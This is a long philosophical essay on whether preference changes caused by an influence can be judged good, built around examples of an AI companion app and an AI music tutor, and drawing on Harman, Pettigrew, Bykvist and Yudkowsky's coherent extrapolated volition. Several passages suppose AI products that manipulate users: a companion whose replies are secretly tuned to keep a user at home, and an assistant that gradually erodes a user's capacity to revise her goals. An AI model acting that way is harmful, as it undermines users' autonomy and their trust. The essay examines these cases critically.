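Paul and Sunstein applied the test to transformative experiences in a 2019 working paper and later in a law journal. In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) argue that the test gives no single answer for such choices, because people might be happy with whichever option they choose. Suppose a relocation service could have given the woman either the companion app or a hiking club membership in her first week in the city. Two years later, she might be glad of whichever she had received, in which case both options pass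 the test.

Commentators have read the working paper differently. Fabian and Dold (2022), in *Agentic preferences*, read it as accepting any nudge that people approve of afterwards, and object that this would permit manipulation. Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, reads it as raising the worry that people may approve only because the nudge has changed their values. He then tries to repair the test of later approval. The 2025 article fits Pettigrew's reading better.

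Paul and Sunstein suggest that welfarist criteria may settle these cases by asking how well each life would go for the person, apart from whether she would approve of it. They acknowledge serious doubts about whether such different lives can share a common measure. The earlier scores for the lawyer's and the stonemason's lives assumed that they can. For the woman, we could compare her health, her loneliness and the number of people she could call in an emergency. Somebody would still have to decide how much each counts, and the hiker and the companion user might decide differently. Looking at welfare directly seems the right response to a tie, but the later self is then no longer the judge.

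### "I'll be glad I did it"

People can also try to predict how their later selves will judge a choice. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, examines when this works. One evening she was deciding whether to work on her paper or see a movie. She realised she would be glad the next day if she worked, and concluded that she should, which seems sensible.

She then imagines a fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a baby. If the girl waits until she is older, she will be better prepared to be a mother and will find it easier to get an education. But she knows that if she conceives now, she will love the child and won't wish that she had waited. She concludes that she should conceive now, which is clearly a mistake. Harman sets out the reasoning roughly like this:

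1. If I make this choice, I will be glad I did, and my gladness will be reasonable and not based on misleading evidence.
2. If I can foresee that I will reasonably prefer something, and I won't be worse informed or a worse judge by then, I should prefer it now.
3. So I should now prefer to make this choice.
4. So I should make it.

Harman accepts step 1 but rejects step 2. Harman thinks the young mother's later preference is entirely reasonable, not the result of love clouding her judgment. The mother can admit that her life would have gone better if she had waited, and still not wish away the child she loves. Her love for this particular child makes the preference reasonable. At fourteen she doesn't yet love the child, so she doesn't yet have that reason. A similar principle about beliefs is more plausible, because beliefs aim at the truth, which stays the same as the girl grows up, while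 who she loves changes.

A simpler objection seems to be that the girl would also be glad if she waited, because she would love the child she had later. Harman agrees that this reveals a problem, but says it doesn't explain what the problem is. Having a baby at fourteen isn't reasonable, but if the girl will be glad either way, we might conclude that both choices are.

Choosing the option that the later self would be gladder about can also mislead. Harman describes a mother of four who is barely making ends meet and knows that a fifth child would leave the whole family worse off. If she has the child, she will find it unbearable to imagine the child not existing. If she doesn't, she will be only mildly glad, as people are when they have been prudent. So she would approve more strongly of the worse choice. Someone who chooses between two AI products by how much their users love them could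 make the same mistake.

Harman still thinks that expected gladness is usually good evidence. She would be glad she worked on the paper because it was the better choice. But gladness is poor evidence when it comes from attachment to someone, or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become. Both may apply to the woman. She is fond of the companion, and the hiker with a full calendar whom she might have become would seem like a stranger to her. The man may be glad because of what he hears in the quartets, which would be evidence that they are worth hearing. He may also be glad because he can't identify with a version of himself who never learned to like them, and he might not know which explanation is right.

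### Approval produced by the influence

The circularity objection to judging by the later self is that an influence strong enough to change what people value can also produce their approval of the change, as in Paul's lobotomy example. The objection assumes only that people would approve of the change whether it was good or bad.

Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of the people whom a system changes for the better approve afterwards, and so do 90% of those whom it changes for the worse. If we start out thinking good and bad changes are equally likely, a user's approval should raise our confidence that the change was good only from 50% to about 51%, while her regret should lower it to about 33%. Asking people afterwards can therefore catch some bad changes, but it does little to confirm good ones.

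Fabian and Dold give the example of researchers who suggested that cafeterias use smaller plates to correct a visual illusion that leads people to take too much food. The researchers argued that customers would be just as satisfied. But people may also judge from the size of a plate how much it is normal to eat, so smaller plates might introduce a bias instead of removing one, and customers could be satisfied in either case.

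One response is to ban such evidence. Harman discusses a proposed rule that a fact can't justify a choice if the fact depends on making that choice. The rule would exclude the woman's approval, since she would not prefer the companion if she had never installed it. Harman doubts that the rule explains everything that goes wrong, because people may reasonably regret some right choices. Suppose it would be best for the woman to give up the companion, but she would miss it so badly that she would always wish she had kept it. She would then prefer having kept it whatever she did, so the rule would not exclude this preference, even though it would be a bad guide to what was best for her. Harman leaves open whether such cases exist.

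### Dorsey on deep preferences

A defender of the later self could say that the worry about origins is misplaced. Dorsey (2018), in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, takes no position on whether the usual examples of adaptive preferences are a problem, but argues that if they are, it can't be because they are adaptive. If he is right, a preference that began as an adaptation can become deep enough to carry as much authority as any other. The woman may have started using the companion to make do, but her preference for it may now shape her plans and her idea of a good life, and she might make real sacrifices to keep it. How the preference began would then be no reason to discount it, just as the stonemason's trade can be right for her at forty even though an unjust rule pushed her into it.

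This is a good answer to anyone who dismisses the woman's approval just because of its history. But the problem about evidence remains, because a thorough influence would also produce deep preferences. As with the gambler at the racetrack, the depth of her preference shows how much she would lose by giving it up, but not whether forming it was good for her.

*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* replies to Dorsey that some adaptive preferences involve an error, because people change the meaning of their reasons for holding them. The woman might still say that she wants above all to be understood. When she arrived in the city, she meant by this that she wanted people who knew her well enough to tell her when she was wrong. If she now means that she wants someone who always sees her side, she is giving a new reason in the same words. She could hold such a preference deeply without noticing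 the change.

This error can be hard to tell from learning. The man used to call the quartets ugly and now calls them beautiful, and he may mean something different by "beautiful". But he can point to a passage and explain what he used to miss in it. The woman would need to give a similar explanation about being understood, in terms her earlier self could follow.

### What would make approval better evidence

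Later approval is more informative when people would be unlikely to give it after a bad change. Suppose that after three months away from the system, 90% of the users it had changed for the better still approved of the change, but only 30% of those it had changed for the worse did. If we again started out 50% confident that a user had changed for the better, that user's approval would raise our confidence to 75%.

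Time away helps because it removes whatever the system was doing to sustain the user's approval, such as flattering her every evening. A few days would not be enough, since the woman might miss the companion without endorsing it. She would also need good company during the break, or she would only be comparing the companion with loneliness. Even then, a preference might survive because the change was good or because it was thorough. Time away is better at exposing approval that depends on continued use than at checking values that have already settled.

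She could also learn how the change came about. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) points out that people have preferences about what changes their preferences. They generally welcome changes they make themselves by seeking knowledge or experience, whereas manipulation happens without their permission. So we can ask the woman about the process as well as the result. She might be happy with her evenings but furious to learn that the company had adjusted the companion's replies to keep her at home.

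This check also has limits. According to the same paper, people can be manipulated even when they know how the manipulation works. In Pettigrew's adoption example, the father was still glad after he learned about the government's blackmail. The woman's views about acceptable influence may have changed too, so it would help to know what she thought of such methods before she installed the app.

It also matters whether her experience could have led her to a different conclusion. Fabian and Dold would rely on what they call agentic preferences, which people form by trying things and noticing how they feel about the results. Someone who hopes to become an astronaut may love her astrochemistry course but keep skipping the gym. If skipping it doesn't upset her, she may conclude that a research job would suit her better. Her preference for research is informative because she could have found that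 she still wanted to be an astronaut. The man's lessons would have worked this way if the tutor let him drop pieces he still didn't enjoy after giving them a fair try. The woman learned much less about friendship in her new city, because she went to only a few dinners with people she barely knew.

People also have to be able to act on what they discover. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* argues that people need to be able to refuse or leave, and to revise their aims, not just get what they appear to want. It warns that an AI assistant could carry out a user's stated goal while gradually reducing her capacity to change it. She might approve sincerely, but we would learn little from her approval, because she could hardly have come to disapprove.

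The man has some evidence that doesn't depend on his tutor, because people learned to love string quartets from concerts, teachers and playing the violin long before AI tutors existed. Independent evidence is harder to find for the woman, because people who prefer an AI companion to their friends have generally used one. She could ask people who once had close friends and chose to live mostly alone, but they may love solitude, whereas she spends her evenings in conversation.

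## Judging by what the person would endorse on reflection

A person's approval of her own preferences may count for more once she has reflected on them. The woman in the companion case is content, but she may never have asked herself whether she wants to be someone who prefers the companion to friends. If she considered this calmly and with all the relevant facts, she might decide that she does not. Harry Frankfurt and John Christman use versions of this reflection to explain which desires are a person's own, while Richard Brandt and Peter Railton use versions of it to explain what is good for that person.

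### Frankfurt on desires about desires

In 1971, Frankfurt argued that having a certain kind of desire about one's own desires makes someone a person. A smoker has a first-order desire for a cigarette and may also have a second-order desire to stop wanting cigarettes. Some second-order desires have little to do with how someone wants to live. *Frankfurt's Theory* describes his example of a psychologist who treats drug addicts and wants to feel their craving, to understand them better, but does not want to take the drug. Frankfurt cares more about second-order volitions, which are desires for a particular first-order desire to lead to action. An unwilling addict does not want his craving to lead him to take the drug, while a willing addict does, and so has made the craving his own.

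If the woman thought about her preference and approved of it, she would resemble the willing addict. Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a second-order desire is just another desire, so it is unclear why it should have authority over a first-order desire, or why it doesn't need a third-order one to approve of it. Frankfurt answers that the series ends when a person commits herself to a desire wholeheartedly. That stops the regress, but it doesn't help much with drift, because two years with the companion could change the woman's commitments as well as what she enjoys.

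### Brandt's test and Railton's adviser

The usual reason for idealizing someone's desires is that people often want something because they are mistaken about it. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart but doesn't know that they are incompatible, so the marriage would do her no good.

Brandt's test, which Nussbaum criticized, comes from *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). A desire is irrational on this test if it would fade under repeated, vivid exposure to the facts. Vividness matters because people can know a fact without its affecting what they want. The woman knows that an old friend has stopped phoning, but she doesn't think about it when she opens the app. Brandt would have her picture the friend at that moment, and also how tired she felt at the last dinner with her colleagues.

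The test is good at removing desires that depend on not thinking about something. But a desire can also survive reflection because it is deeply ingrained, and a long enough influence could ingrain a desire that deeply.

Going by what the informed person would want for herself raises another difficulty. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, imagines an uneducated labourer whose fully informed self has learned mathematics and loves proving theorems. That self's wish to work on a hard problem has little to do with a good life for the labourer.

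Railton avoids this by making the idealized self an adviser who says what the actual self should want. The labourer's adviser can take into account that he has never studied algebra. In the music case, the man's adviser would not send him to a string quartet concert in his first week, but might well recommend the lessons. Asking the adviser is better than asking the earlier self, who would have refused them.

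Shemmer doubts that the informed self, as adviser, has any standard for adjusting the advice. An informed self could simply want his actual self to suffer. If we require the adviser to be benevolent, we assume the idea of a person's good that the theory was supposed to define. Shemmer also describes someone who has eaten only chocolate ice cream but whose informed self has tried vanilla and prefers it. Tasting vanilla caused the informed self's preference, but it gives the actual self no reason to want vanilla unless vanilla serves something he already wants.

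The natural reply is that he would enjoy it. Shemmer answers that someone who explains a person's good through desires cannot appeal to enjoyment here, since desires were meant to explain why enjoyment is good. That seems correct, but most people would rather keep the reply and give up the theory. If the man's adviser can recommend quartets because they are worth enjoying, then something other than his desires helps determine what is good for him.

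### Christman on learning where a desire came from

Christman also considers a desire's history, asking whether the person would feel alienated from the desire if she reflected on how she came to have it. Being alienated from a desire means rejecting it as foreign or as a constraint, which goes further than wishing it were weaker. The reflection must be free of distorting influences such as manipulation.

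Christman's test is less demanding than Bruckner's, which requires the person to endorse the preference. A man may think it a pity that he inherited his father's loyalty to a football team and still feel that the loyalty is his. Christman's test suits preferences that change gradually because it doesn't require anyone to have made a decision. The woman only has to react to the whole history of her two years. She might accept that her preference began in loneliness but feel alienated from it if the company had secretly tuned the companion's replies.

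Christman's requirement that reflection not be distorted is meant to cover cases where the influence has also changed what the user finds alienating. But to apply it, we need to know whether two years with the companion have distorted her judgement or informed it, which is what we were trying to find out.

### Whether anyone could be fully informed

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), Sobel argues that the full-information approach is unworkable, and Connie Rosati published similar objections the next year. Both start from the premise that the idealized self has to know what different lives are like for the person living them.

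*Against utilitarianism*, which reconstructs Sobel's argument, separates two ways of getting this knowledge. In the first, the idealized self lives the lives one after another, but each life would affect how she experienced the next. If the woman's idealized self spent ten years among close friends and then ten with the companion, she would come to the companion missing her friends. If she started with the companion, she would come to her friends used to someone who is always free and never bored. Her verdict might depend on the order, and either way she would not learn what the second life is like for someone who has not lived the first.

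Alternatively, the person could live each life without remembering the others, then get all the memories back at the end. This gives each life a fair trial, but she may have judged the same life differently while living different lives, and it is unclear how she should combine those judgements.

Rosati doubts that anyone could compare very different lives. Norlin (1995), reviewing her article, explains that choosing between licorice and peach ice cream doesn't change a person's tastes, but choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness does, because each life needs a different sort of person to appreciate it. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that they had no personality left on which to base a preference.

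Rosati also asks why the actual person should listen to the adviser. Someone who lacks empathy may not care what an empathetic adviser wants for her, just as someone who hates chocolate needn't order chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-obsessed self would. Sobel suggests that the adviser might even find our lives so pathetic that the adviser would wish us dead.

Several replies lower the requirements. Norlin thinks Rosati has shown that such an adviser is hard to imagine, but not that one is impossible. He adds that her objections don't apply to theories that require only the information a person is capable of having. Stephen Campbell would compare lives two at a time and accept a rough ranking, as people do with ice cream. Anton Tupa argues that one can judge a life without adopting the point of view of the person living it, because knowing what something is like is different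 from evaluating it.

On the question of authority, Beaulieu replies in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that a person's ideals are part of the motivation we idealize, so the adviser starts with those ideals. According to Shemmer, Rosati herself grants that the adviser need not be the same person in the ordinary sense. The adviser can have authority if it addresses the concerns that first led the person to want a wider view.

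These replies are good enough for the woman's purposes, because she isn't choosing among all possible lives and has some experience of both the lives she is comparing. But if we accept limited information, there are many possible well-informed versions of her, and they may disagree. One reader of *Against utilitarianism* suggests that in such cases neither life is better than the other. That would be acceptable for a theory of well-being, but it wouldn't tell us whether her drift was a loss.

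David Enoch raised a different objection in 2005. We check a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If whatever the watch showed became the correct time, there would be no reason to check. Similarly, if a person's desires make things good for her, it is odd to insist on correcting them first. A possible answer is that the woman who wants to marry her sweetheart wants the marriage she imagines, and the real one would be different, so correcting her picture of it respects what she wants. This justifies giving people accurate information about their options, but it doesn't obviously justify making them calmer, cleverer or more sympathetic.

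### Hausman on purified preferences

Economists have their own version of the idealized self. When someone appears to make a mistake, some economists try to infer the "purified" preferences that the person would have acted on without the error. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, argues that this works for false beliefs but not for much else.

In *Hamlet*, Gertrude drinks wine without knowing that it is poisoned. This is a mistake by her own preferences, because she would not have drunk it had she known. Hausman contrasts her with Mary, a borderline diabetic who knows the risks but takes a second helping of chocolate mousse and regrets it the next morning. Behavioural economists have found that people often form their preferences only when they have to choose. If so, Mary may have had no underlying preference about the mousse, and an economist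 who claims to purify her preferences by saying she truly preferred to abstain is inventing them.

Hausman would instead rely on rules of thumb about what is usually good for people, such as the idea that overeating tends to harm them. He thinks such rules can justify putting fruit at the front of a cafeteria display, though they are a questionable basis for coercion.

His criticism counts against the claim that the woman still wants friends deep down, since she may have no hidden ranking that puts them first. But people don't construct all their preferences on the spot. Hausman mentions Maryanne, a longtime vegetarian, who might rank the unfamiliar vegetarian dishes on a menu differently on another day but is unlikely to order a steak. Unlike Mary, who may have had no settled ranking to idealize, the woman has had two similarly stable rankings, an old one that put friends first and a present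 one that puts the companion first.

### Where idealization should start

To work out what a person would endorse on reflection, we have to start from some set of values. If her values have drifted, this method settles the case only if we reach the same verdict whether we start from her earlier values or her later ones.

Suppose we give the woman's earlier and later selves the same accurate account of her next ten years in each life. They learn how often friends would let her down, who would visit her in hospital, and that the company could change the companion or shut it down. They also learn that friends would need things from her and the companion would not. Both selves understand all of this correctly, but the earlier self objects to the companion because it would need nothing from her, while the later self finds that a relief.

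These numbers are invented to make the structure clearer. The first two rows score each life on how much other people need her and how easy the company is, and both selves accept these scores. The last two rows are weighted averages.

| | Friends | Companion |
|---|---|---|
| Being needed | 8 | 1 |
| Ease | 3 | 9 |
| Earlier self (70% being needed, 30% ease) | 6.5 | 3.4 |
| Later self (20% being needed, 80% ease) | 4.0 | 7.4 |

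Information can still change her ratings. If the later self had mistakenly given friends only 1 for ease, she would have rated the life with friends 2.4 overall, and correcting the mistake would raise that to 4.0. But she would still prefer the companion, because the remaining disagreement is about the weights. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue more generally that a genuine change of values, unlike learning, doesn't make the new preferences more informed or rational than the old ones.

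Kanwal and Tran propose a formal measure of reflective endorsement based on the person's later values. They define it as J(τ) = D(τ; θ_T), where τ is the whole course of events, θ_T is the person's preferences at the final time T, and D measures how far she supports τ when she looks back on it with those preferences. They acknowledge that the result depends on the date chosen, and mention measuring endorsement over a period as an alternative. With a single final date, a system can raise the score by changing θ_T as well as by improving τ. Starting from the earlier values prevents this, but ignores anything the person has since come to appreciate.

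In the music case, the starting point may matter less. The man's earlier self already wanted to learn about music. If he could hear what the quartets have to offer, he might come to value them for the same reasons his later self does. If both selves agreed, that would be good evidence that he had learned something. The evidence would be weaker if informing the earlier self took the same two years of lessons.

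The two selves may also disagree about how to reflect. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) observes that the requirements of idealization, such as enough time and no pressure, are themselves meta-preferences. The woman's earlier self might want to think it over with old friends, because they would tell her if she was fooling herself. Her later self might prefer to think alone, or with the companion. If each self chooses her own method, they are more likely to reach different conclusions.

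### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known proposal that relies on idealized values converging comes from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes that a future AI far more capable than people should act on what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. The proposal concerns billions of people, but the same idea can be applied to one person's earlier and later selves.

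His simplest example is Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, when the diamond is in box B. Anyone trying to help Fred would give him box B. Harder cases require more extrapolation, and Yudkowsky describes three things that can go wrong:

- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as she is now.
- Spread is how unpredictable the result is, for instance because several outcomes are likely.
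- Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone would want a banana only if she didn't have one.

Yudkowsky allows that people's idealized wishes may diverge on some questions, and there the AI should leave the options open. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the proposal, gives the example of an AI that stops other machines from destroying humanity but doesn't interfere with people's choice of pizza toppings. If people's wishes seemed to agree on nothing, the designers should suspect their method of extrapolating. The proposal therefore depends on people's idealized wishes agreeing on enough to be worth acting on.

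For the woman, that bet looks fairly safe on some points. Both her idealized selves would probably object if the company secretly discouraged her from going out, and both would want her to be able to make friends if she chose to. They could also agree about the companion without having the same values. With the scores in the table, friends score higher whenever being needed gets more than about 46% of the weight. Reflection would settle the question if it moved both selves to the same side of that threshold, but nothing guarantees that it would.

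Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* argues against expecting people's moral views to converge much as they reflect. Two people who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions will still be close together after ten metres, but far apart after a hundred miles. The paper suggests that people may agree morally now partly because they have reflected so little, and that relying on different AI advisers could widen the gaps. The woman's two selves share a childhood, a temperament and most of their memories, so they are more likely to converge than two strangers. But they already disagree about the companion, and more reflection could give each better arguments for her own side.

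It may also matter whether we look for agreement before or after extrapolating. A commenter on *CEV*, an online post about the proposal, says that coherence gets harder the more we extrapolate, and suggests first finding what people agree on and then extrapolating from that. For the woman, this would mean starting from wishes she had both before and after her preferences changed, such as wanting someone to talk to in the evening. Such wishes fit either life, so starting from them makes agreement easier by leaving out most of what her two selves disagree about.

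Yudkowsky leaves open whether different starting definitions would lead to the same endpoint. He doesn't think people's present values should automatically have a veto, and points out that many Americans in 1800 would have been horrified by the America of 2000, in some cases because slavery was gone. But he is much more cautious about everyday life, where he says people trying to help a friend shouldn't extrapolate beyond what the friend would readily agree to. If the friend hears the argument and still disagrees, the friend's answer stands. By this rule, the woman's old friends can tell her why they think she is making a mistake, but once she has heard them, they shouldn't claim to know what she really wants.

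### When the AI arranges the reflection

All of these theories are harder to apply if the system that changed someone's preferences also guides her reflection on them. According to Arbital, designers can't simply have an AI predict what civilizations would think in a thousand years, because the AI would affect the answer.

In *Humans are not agents*, Stuart Armstrong shows how little influence it can take to determine what someone endorses on reflection. He imagines someone who doesn't want to live beyond a hundred but who, every year, wants to live another year. The person has no settled view about which of these conflicting preferences should win. We manage this person's diary and must schedule a meeting with one of two philosophers, one who will argue for following long-term preferences and one who will argue for following short-term ones. Whichever philosopher the person meets first will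 persuade them permanently. We are trying to satisfy the person's preferences, but our scheduling also decides what those preferences will be.

Neither philosopher has to lie or put pressure on anyone. The person could think carefully, approve of the result at every level Frankfurt describes, and feel no alienation after learning about the diary. But with the opposite appointment, the person would have given a different answer just as sincerely. Sobel worried that the order of experiences could change an imaginary adviser's verdict, and here the order changes a real person's values.

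If the woman asks her companion to help her think about the past two years, it has to choose what to bring up first. It could begin with the friend who stopped phoning or with the dinners that wore her out, and both would be accurate. Choosing at random would keep the company's interests out of the decision, but her answer might still depend on which came first.

It would be better to let her hear both cases before she settles on an answer. Armstrong's story rules this out, but it is usually possible in ordinary life. Someone with no stake in how she spends her evenings could choose the material, and some weeks later she could hear the two sides in the opposite order and answer again. If her answer changed with the order, she would know that she hadn't made up her mind. If it stayed the same, she could be more confident that it didn't depend on who spoke first, although she would still be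 reflecting with the values she has now.

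## Weighing many selves when change comes in small steps

If a person's earlier and later selves still disagree after reflecting, we could give each self a share of the decision instead of looking for a single judge. Pettigrew thinks people should choose this way. On his view, a person making a decision acts for every self they have been or will be, much as a government acts for citizens who want different things.

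### Two prospective parents

Each self has what Pettigrew calls local utilities, numbers that measure how much that self values each possible life as a whole. The global utility of a life is a weighted average of the local utilities that the selves in that life give it. A person should choose the life with the highest global utility.

In his Happy Parent case, a man is deciding whether to adopt a child. He slightly prefers to stay child-free, but he knows he would come to love being a parent. His local utilities are:

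| | Child-free life | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 12 | 8 |
| Later, if he adopts | 4 | 128 |
| Later, if he does not adopt | 12 | 8 |

Suppose his present self gets 3/4 of the weight and his later self gets 1/4. Life as a parent then scores 3/4 × 8 + 1/4 × 128 = 38. The child-free life scores 12, because his present self and the later self he would have in that life both value it at 12. So he should adopt, although he now prefers not to.

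In Unhappy Parent, the man slightly prefers having a child. He now values life as a parent at 128 and the child-free life at 120, and he will keep these values if he doesn't adopt. If he does adopt, he will value his life as a parent at only 12 but the child-free alternative at 8, so he will still be glad he adopted. Although he favors adopting both before and after, with the same weights it scores only 3/4 × 128 + 1/4 × 12 = 99, against 120 for staying child-free. This seems right, since slightly regretting that he didn't adopt is better for him than living a life he would hardly value.

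The result in Happy Parent is more worrying. If the present self has weight w, life as a parent scores 8w + 128(1 − w), which is below 12 only if w is more than 116/120. The present self would need about 97% of the weight for its preference to prevail. If the later self valued parenthood at 1,280, the present self would need 99.7%. An influence can therefore override the present self's preference by creating a very satisfied later self.

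Pettigrew uses global utilities to repair the "as judged by themselves" test for nudges, so that a nudge is legitimate only if the person's global utilities favour it both before and after. He introduced Happy Parent as a case where it seems wrong for a government to nudge the man into adopting, but with these numbers the nudge passes the repaired test. It would fail if the later self valued parenthood at less than 24, so the result depends on how enthusiastic the man would become. A company could pass the same test by making its users adore their companions.

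### Who sets the weights

According to Pettigrew, the present self sets the weights, within some moral limits, and doesn't have to consider what weights the other selves would choose. It should give every self some weight unless that self's values are abhorrent, and a self who will bear most of the effects of a decision may deserve more.

Past selves can have a claim too. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes Blandine, who wanted for years to play in a band. She gave up time with her friends to practise, and to study so that she could support herself while she made music. Then she lost interest in music and won a place to read physics, which she could not have done without the studying. Pettigrew thinks she may reasonably give some weight to what her earlier selves wanted, because she benefits from their sacrifices, and that people in her position are sometimes obliged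 to. This partly answers Parfit's example of his lost wish to be a poet, because a past desire may be a weak reason in itself but a better one if the present self owes something to the self who had it.

A weighted sum can also favour adapting to injustice. Suppose a woman values her oppressive society at 2 and the fairer one she could help bring about at 6. If her past, present and future selves count equally, the sum favours giving up her activism and learning to like the oppression, as long as she would come to value her current society at more than 14. Pettigrew finds such conclusions monstrous. One remedy is to give no weight to a self with impermissible values. Another, which also covers milder cases, is to give a self less weight the further its values are from the present self's.

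This second remedy gives some protection against very satisfied later selves, because a self gets less weight as its values become more extreme. But the weight has to fall quickly. In Happy Parent, the present self prevails only if the later self's share of the weight is below about 3%, and that limit roughly halves each time the later self's enthusiasm doubles.

Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, doubts that closeness is the right guide. In one of Pettigrew's examples, Fernando can commit 10% of his pension to charity now, but he knows that when he retires he will want to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. His present self gets more weight because it is closer, so he should commit the money. Burri imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and will want to give to charity later. By the same reasoning she should commit the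 money to portraits, yet it seems reasonable for her to give more weight to her better, later values. Pettigrew's theory can allow this, but only because it leaves the weights so open. Burri concludes that the theory offers limited practical guidance, though she doubts that any decision theory could do much better.

Closeness has the same effect in the companion and music cases. On the first day, both later selves have values far from the present ones, so both get little weight. We would need some other reason to trust the man's later self before giving it more weight than the woman's.

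Most people have never decided how much weight to give each of their selves. Pettigrew thinks a government may nudge such a person towards a life that will change her values only if it has strong evidence that she would choose weights that favour the nudge. Otherwise a powerful actor would be shaping people's aims, which he compares to putting party propaganda in schools. His worry seems to apply equally to a company whose product talks with someone every evening. The woman in the companion case never decided how much her future self should count, and the company would profit if she gave that self a lot of weight.

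### Whether the numbers share a scale

The sum in Happy Parent makes sense only if the later self's 128 and the present self's 8 are on the same scale. One common scale comes from the zero-one rule, which gives each self's worst outcome 0 and its best outcome 1. If the two lives were the only outcomes the man had considered, his present self would give the child-free life 1 and parenthood 0, while his later self as a parent would do the opposite. With weights of 3/4 and 1/4, parenthood would then score 0.25 and the child-free life 1. The preferences and weights are the same as before, but now he should not adopt.

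Pettigrew rejects this rule because it fails for people like Michael, who keeps imagining worse things that could happen. Under the rule, each new horror becomes the bottom of his scale and pushes everything else up, so a lemon ice cream seems worth more to him just because he has thought of a worse form of torture.

Pettigrew suggests asking people to match differences instead. A new parent might judge that he values life as a parent more than he used to, and that the increase is as large as the difference in value he once saw between two other outcomes. Two suitable judgments of this kind are enough to put both selves on one scale. But he has to remember how much things used to matter to him, which may be possible after an abrupt change like adoption but is harder after two years of gradual change.

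### Bykvist on judging only the life one leads

In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist (2007) would give the present self no say over a life that would change its values. He considers a woman who will wish she were single if she marries and wish she were married if she stays single, so asking which life she prefers doesn't settle the choice. Bykvist would compare how she would feel about being married if she were married with how she would feel about being single if she were single.

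Bykvist's view can go against a preference that a person would hold in either life. Suppose that in life A she would rate A at 0, meaning she is indifferent to it, and life B at −2. In life B she would rate B at 6 and A at 8. She would prefer A whichever life she led, yet Bykvist says B is better for her, because she would like B while living it but would be indifferent to A while living A.

He defends this with a starker example. A person would hate both lives if she led the first, and love both if she led the second. The second life seems clearly better, and it would be odd to rate it lower because she would have hated it if she had led the first.

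If we compare only the later selves in Pettigrew's cases, Bykvist's method favours adoption by 128 to 12 in Happy Parent and the child-free life by 120 to 12 in Unhappy Parent. The method avoids the problem of weights but still needs a common scale. It also gives the very satisfied later self more power, because the present self can no longer outweigh it, even with 97% of the weight.

Bykvist compares only equally worthwhile lives and assumes that the attitudes in them are equally rational, informed and autonomous, which might exclude approval produced by manipulation. He also assumes that a person's attitudes stay the same throughout each life, and says that his account doesn't settle conflicts between attitudes at different times. In drift, the woman who wanted friends and the woman who prefers the companion belong to the same life, so we still have to decide which of them should judge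 it.

### A chain of thirty steps

A prospective parent knows in advance that she faces a choice. Pettigrew notes that values can also shift gradually with no particular cause, as in what the playwright Alan Bennett called the "dreary safari" from left to right in politics. Someone who drifts, in Ullmann-Margalit's sense, doesn't know that she is making a big decision, so we have to ask how each of her many selves along the way would judge it.

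Here is a simple constructed example. At first, a woman's ideal is to spend 0.80 of her free time with friends. Each month she spends 0.02 less than her current ideal, and then her ideal falls to match. After 30 months it is 0.20. Let the loss to any self be the squared distance between the share of time in question and that self's ideal. Then:

- Each step costs the self who takes it 0.02² = 0.0004.
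- All 30 steps together cost 30 × 0.0004 = 0.012.
- The first self judges the end point to be a loss of (0.80 − 0.20)² = 0.36.

The first self's loss is 30 times the total loss felt along the way. Smaller steps widen the gap. With 300 steps of 0.002, the total felt loss falls to 0.0012, while the first self still sees a loss of 0.36. This is a problem for any proposal that only limits how far an AI system may shift someone's preferences at a time.

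The gap depends on squaring the distance. If loss were equal to the distance, each step would add 0.02, for a total of 0.60 over all 30 steps, the same loss the first self sees. Squaring assumes that people mind small departures from their ideal disproportionately little, which seems a fair description of changes too small to notice.

The last self has an equal complaint in the other direction. Her ideal is 0.20, so she assigns the starting point a loss of 0.36. A self halfway along, with an ideal of 0.50, assigns both ends a loss of 0.09. We can't tell from the numbers alone which self is right. They would also be the same if they described the man's share of listening time spent on tuneful songs.

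We can apply Pettigrew's weighted sum to the chain if we assume that each self judges the whole life by where it ends. If the woman had never drifted, every one of her selves would have wanted 0.80 and had it. With drift, only the last self is fully satisfied. The sum is therefore higher without drift as long as any earlier self has some weight, and it would also be higher if the man were kept on his old songs. Drift can give a higher sum only if the later selves value their lives more than the earlier selves would have valued theirs, as the happy parent does. So the result again depends on how strongly each self feels, which is the hardest thing to compare.

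Weighting selves by closeness gives little lasting protection if the woman chooses again every month. On the first day, her first self makes the choice and objects to the end point. By the fifteenth month, the self choosing has an ideal of 0.50 and gives most weight to selves near that. The first self's objection counts for less with each step, even though nobody has answered it.

### Von Weizsäcker on steps that never lead back

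The economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker is more optimistic about long chains of small changes. In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* (2013), he asks how economists can judge whether people are better off if their preferences depend on how they live. A person may prefer A when she is used to A, and B when she is used to B. He suggests that if she could get from A to B by steps she approves of as she takes them, but could not get back in the same way, then B is better in a certain sense.

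Von Weizsäcker uses "adaptive preferences" to mean a bias towards one's present state, whatever caused it. His definition requires only that if someone prefers a new option before getting used to it, she still prefers it afterwards. For example, someone who lives in Berlin but would rather live in Paris will still prefer Paris once she has settled there. Elster's fox gave up on grapes because he couldn't have them, but von Weizsäcker's definition doesn't require anything to be out of reach.

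His main result is that, under some further assumptions, people whose preferences are adaptive in this way never approve a series of steps that brings them back to where they started. The converse, that people who never approve such a series have adaptive preferences, also holds if a person's choices with a given budget eventually settle in the same place whatever preferences she began with.

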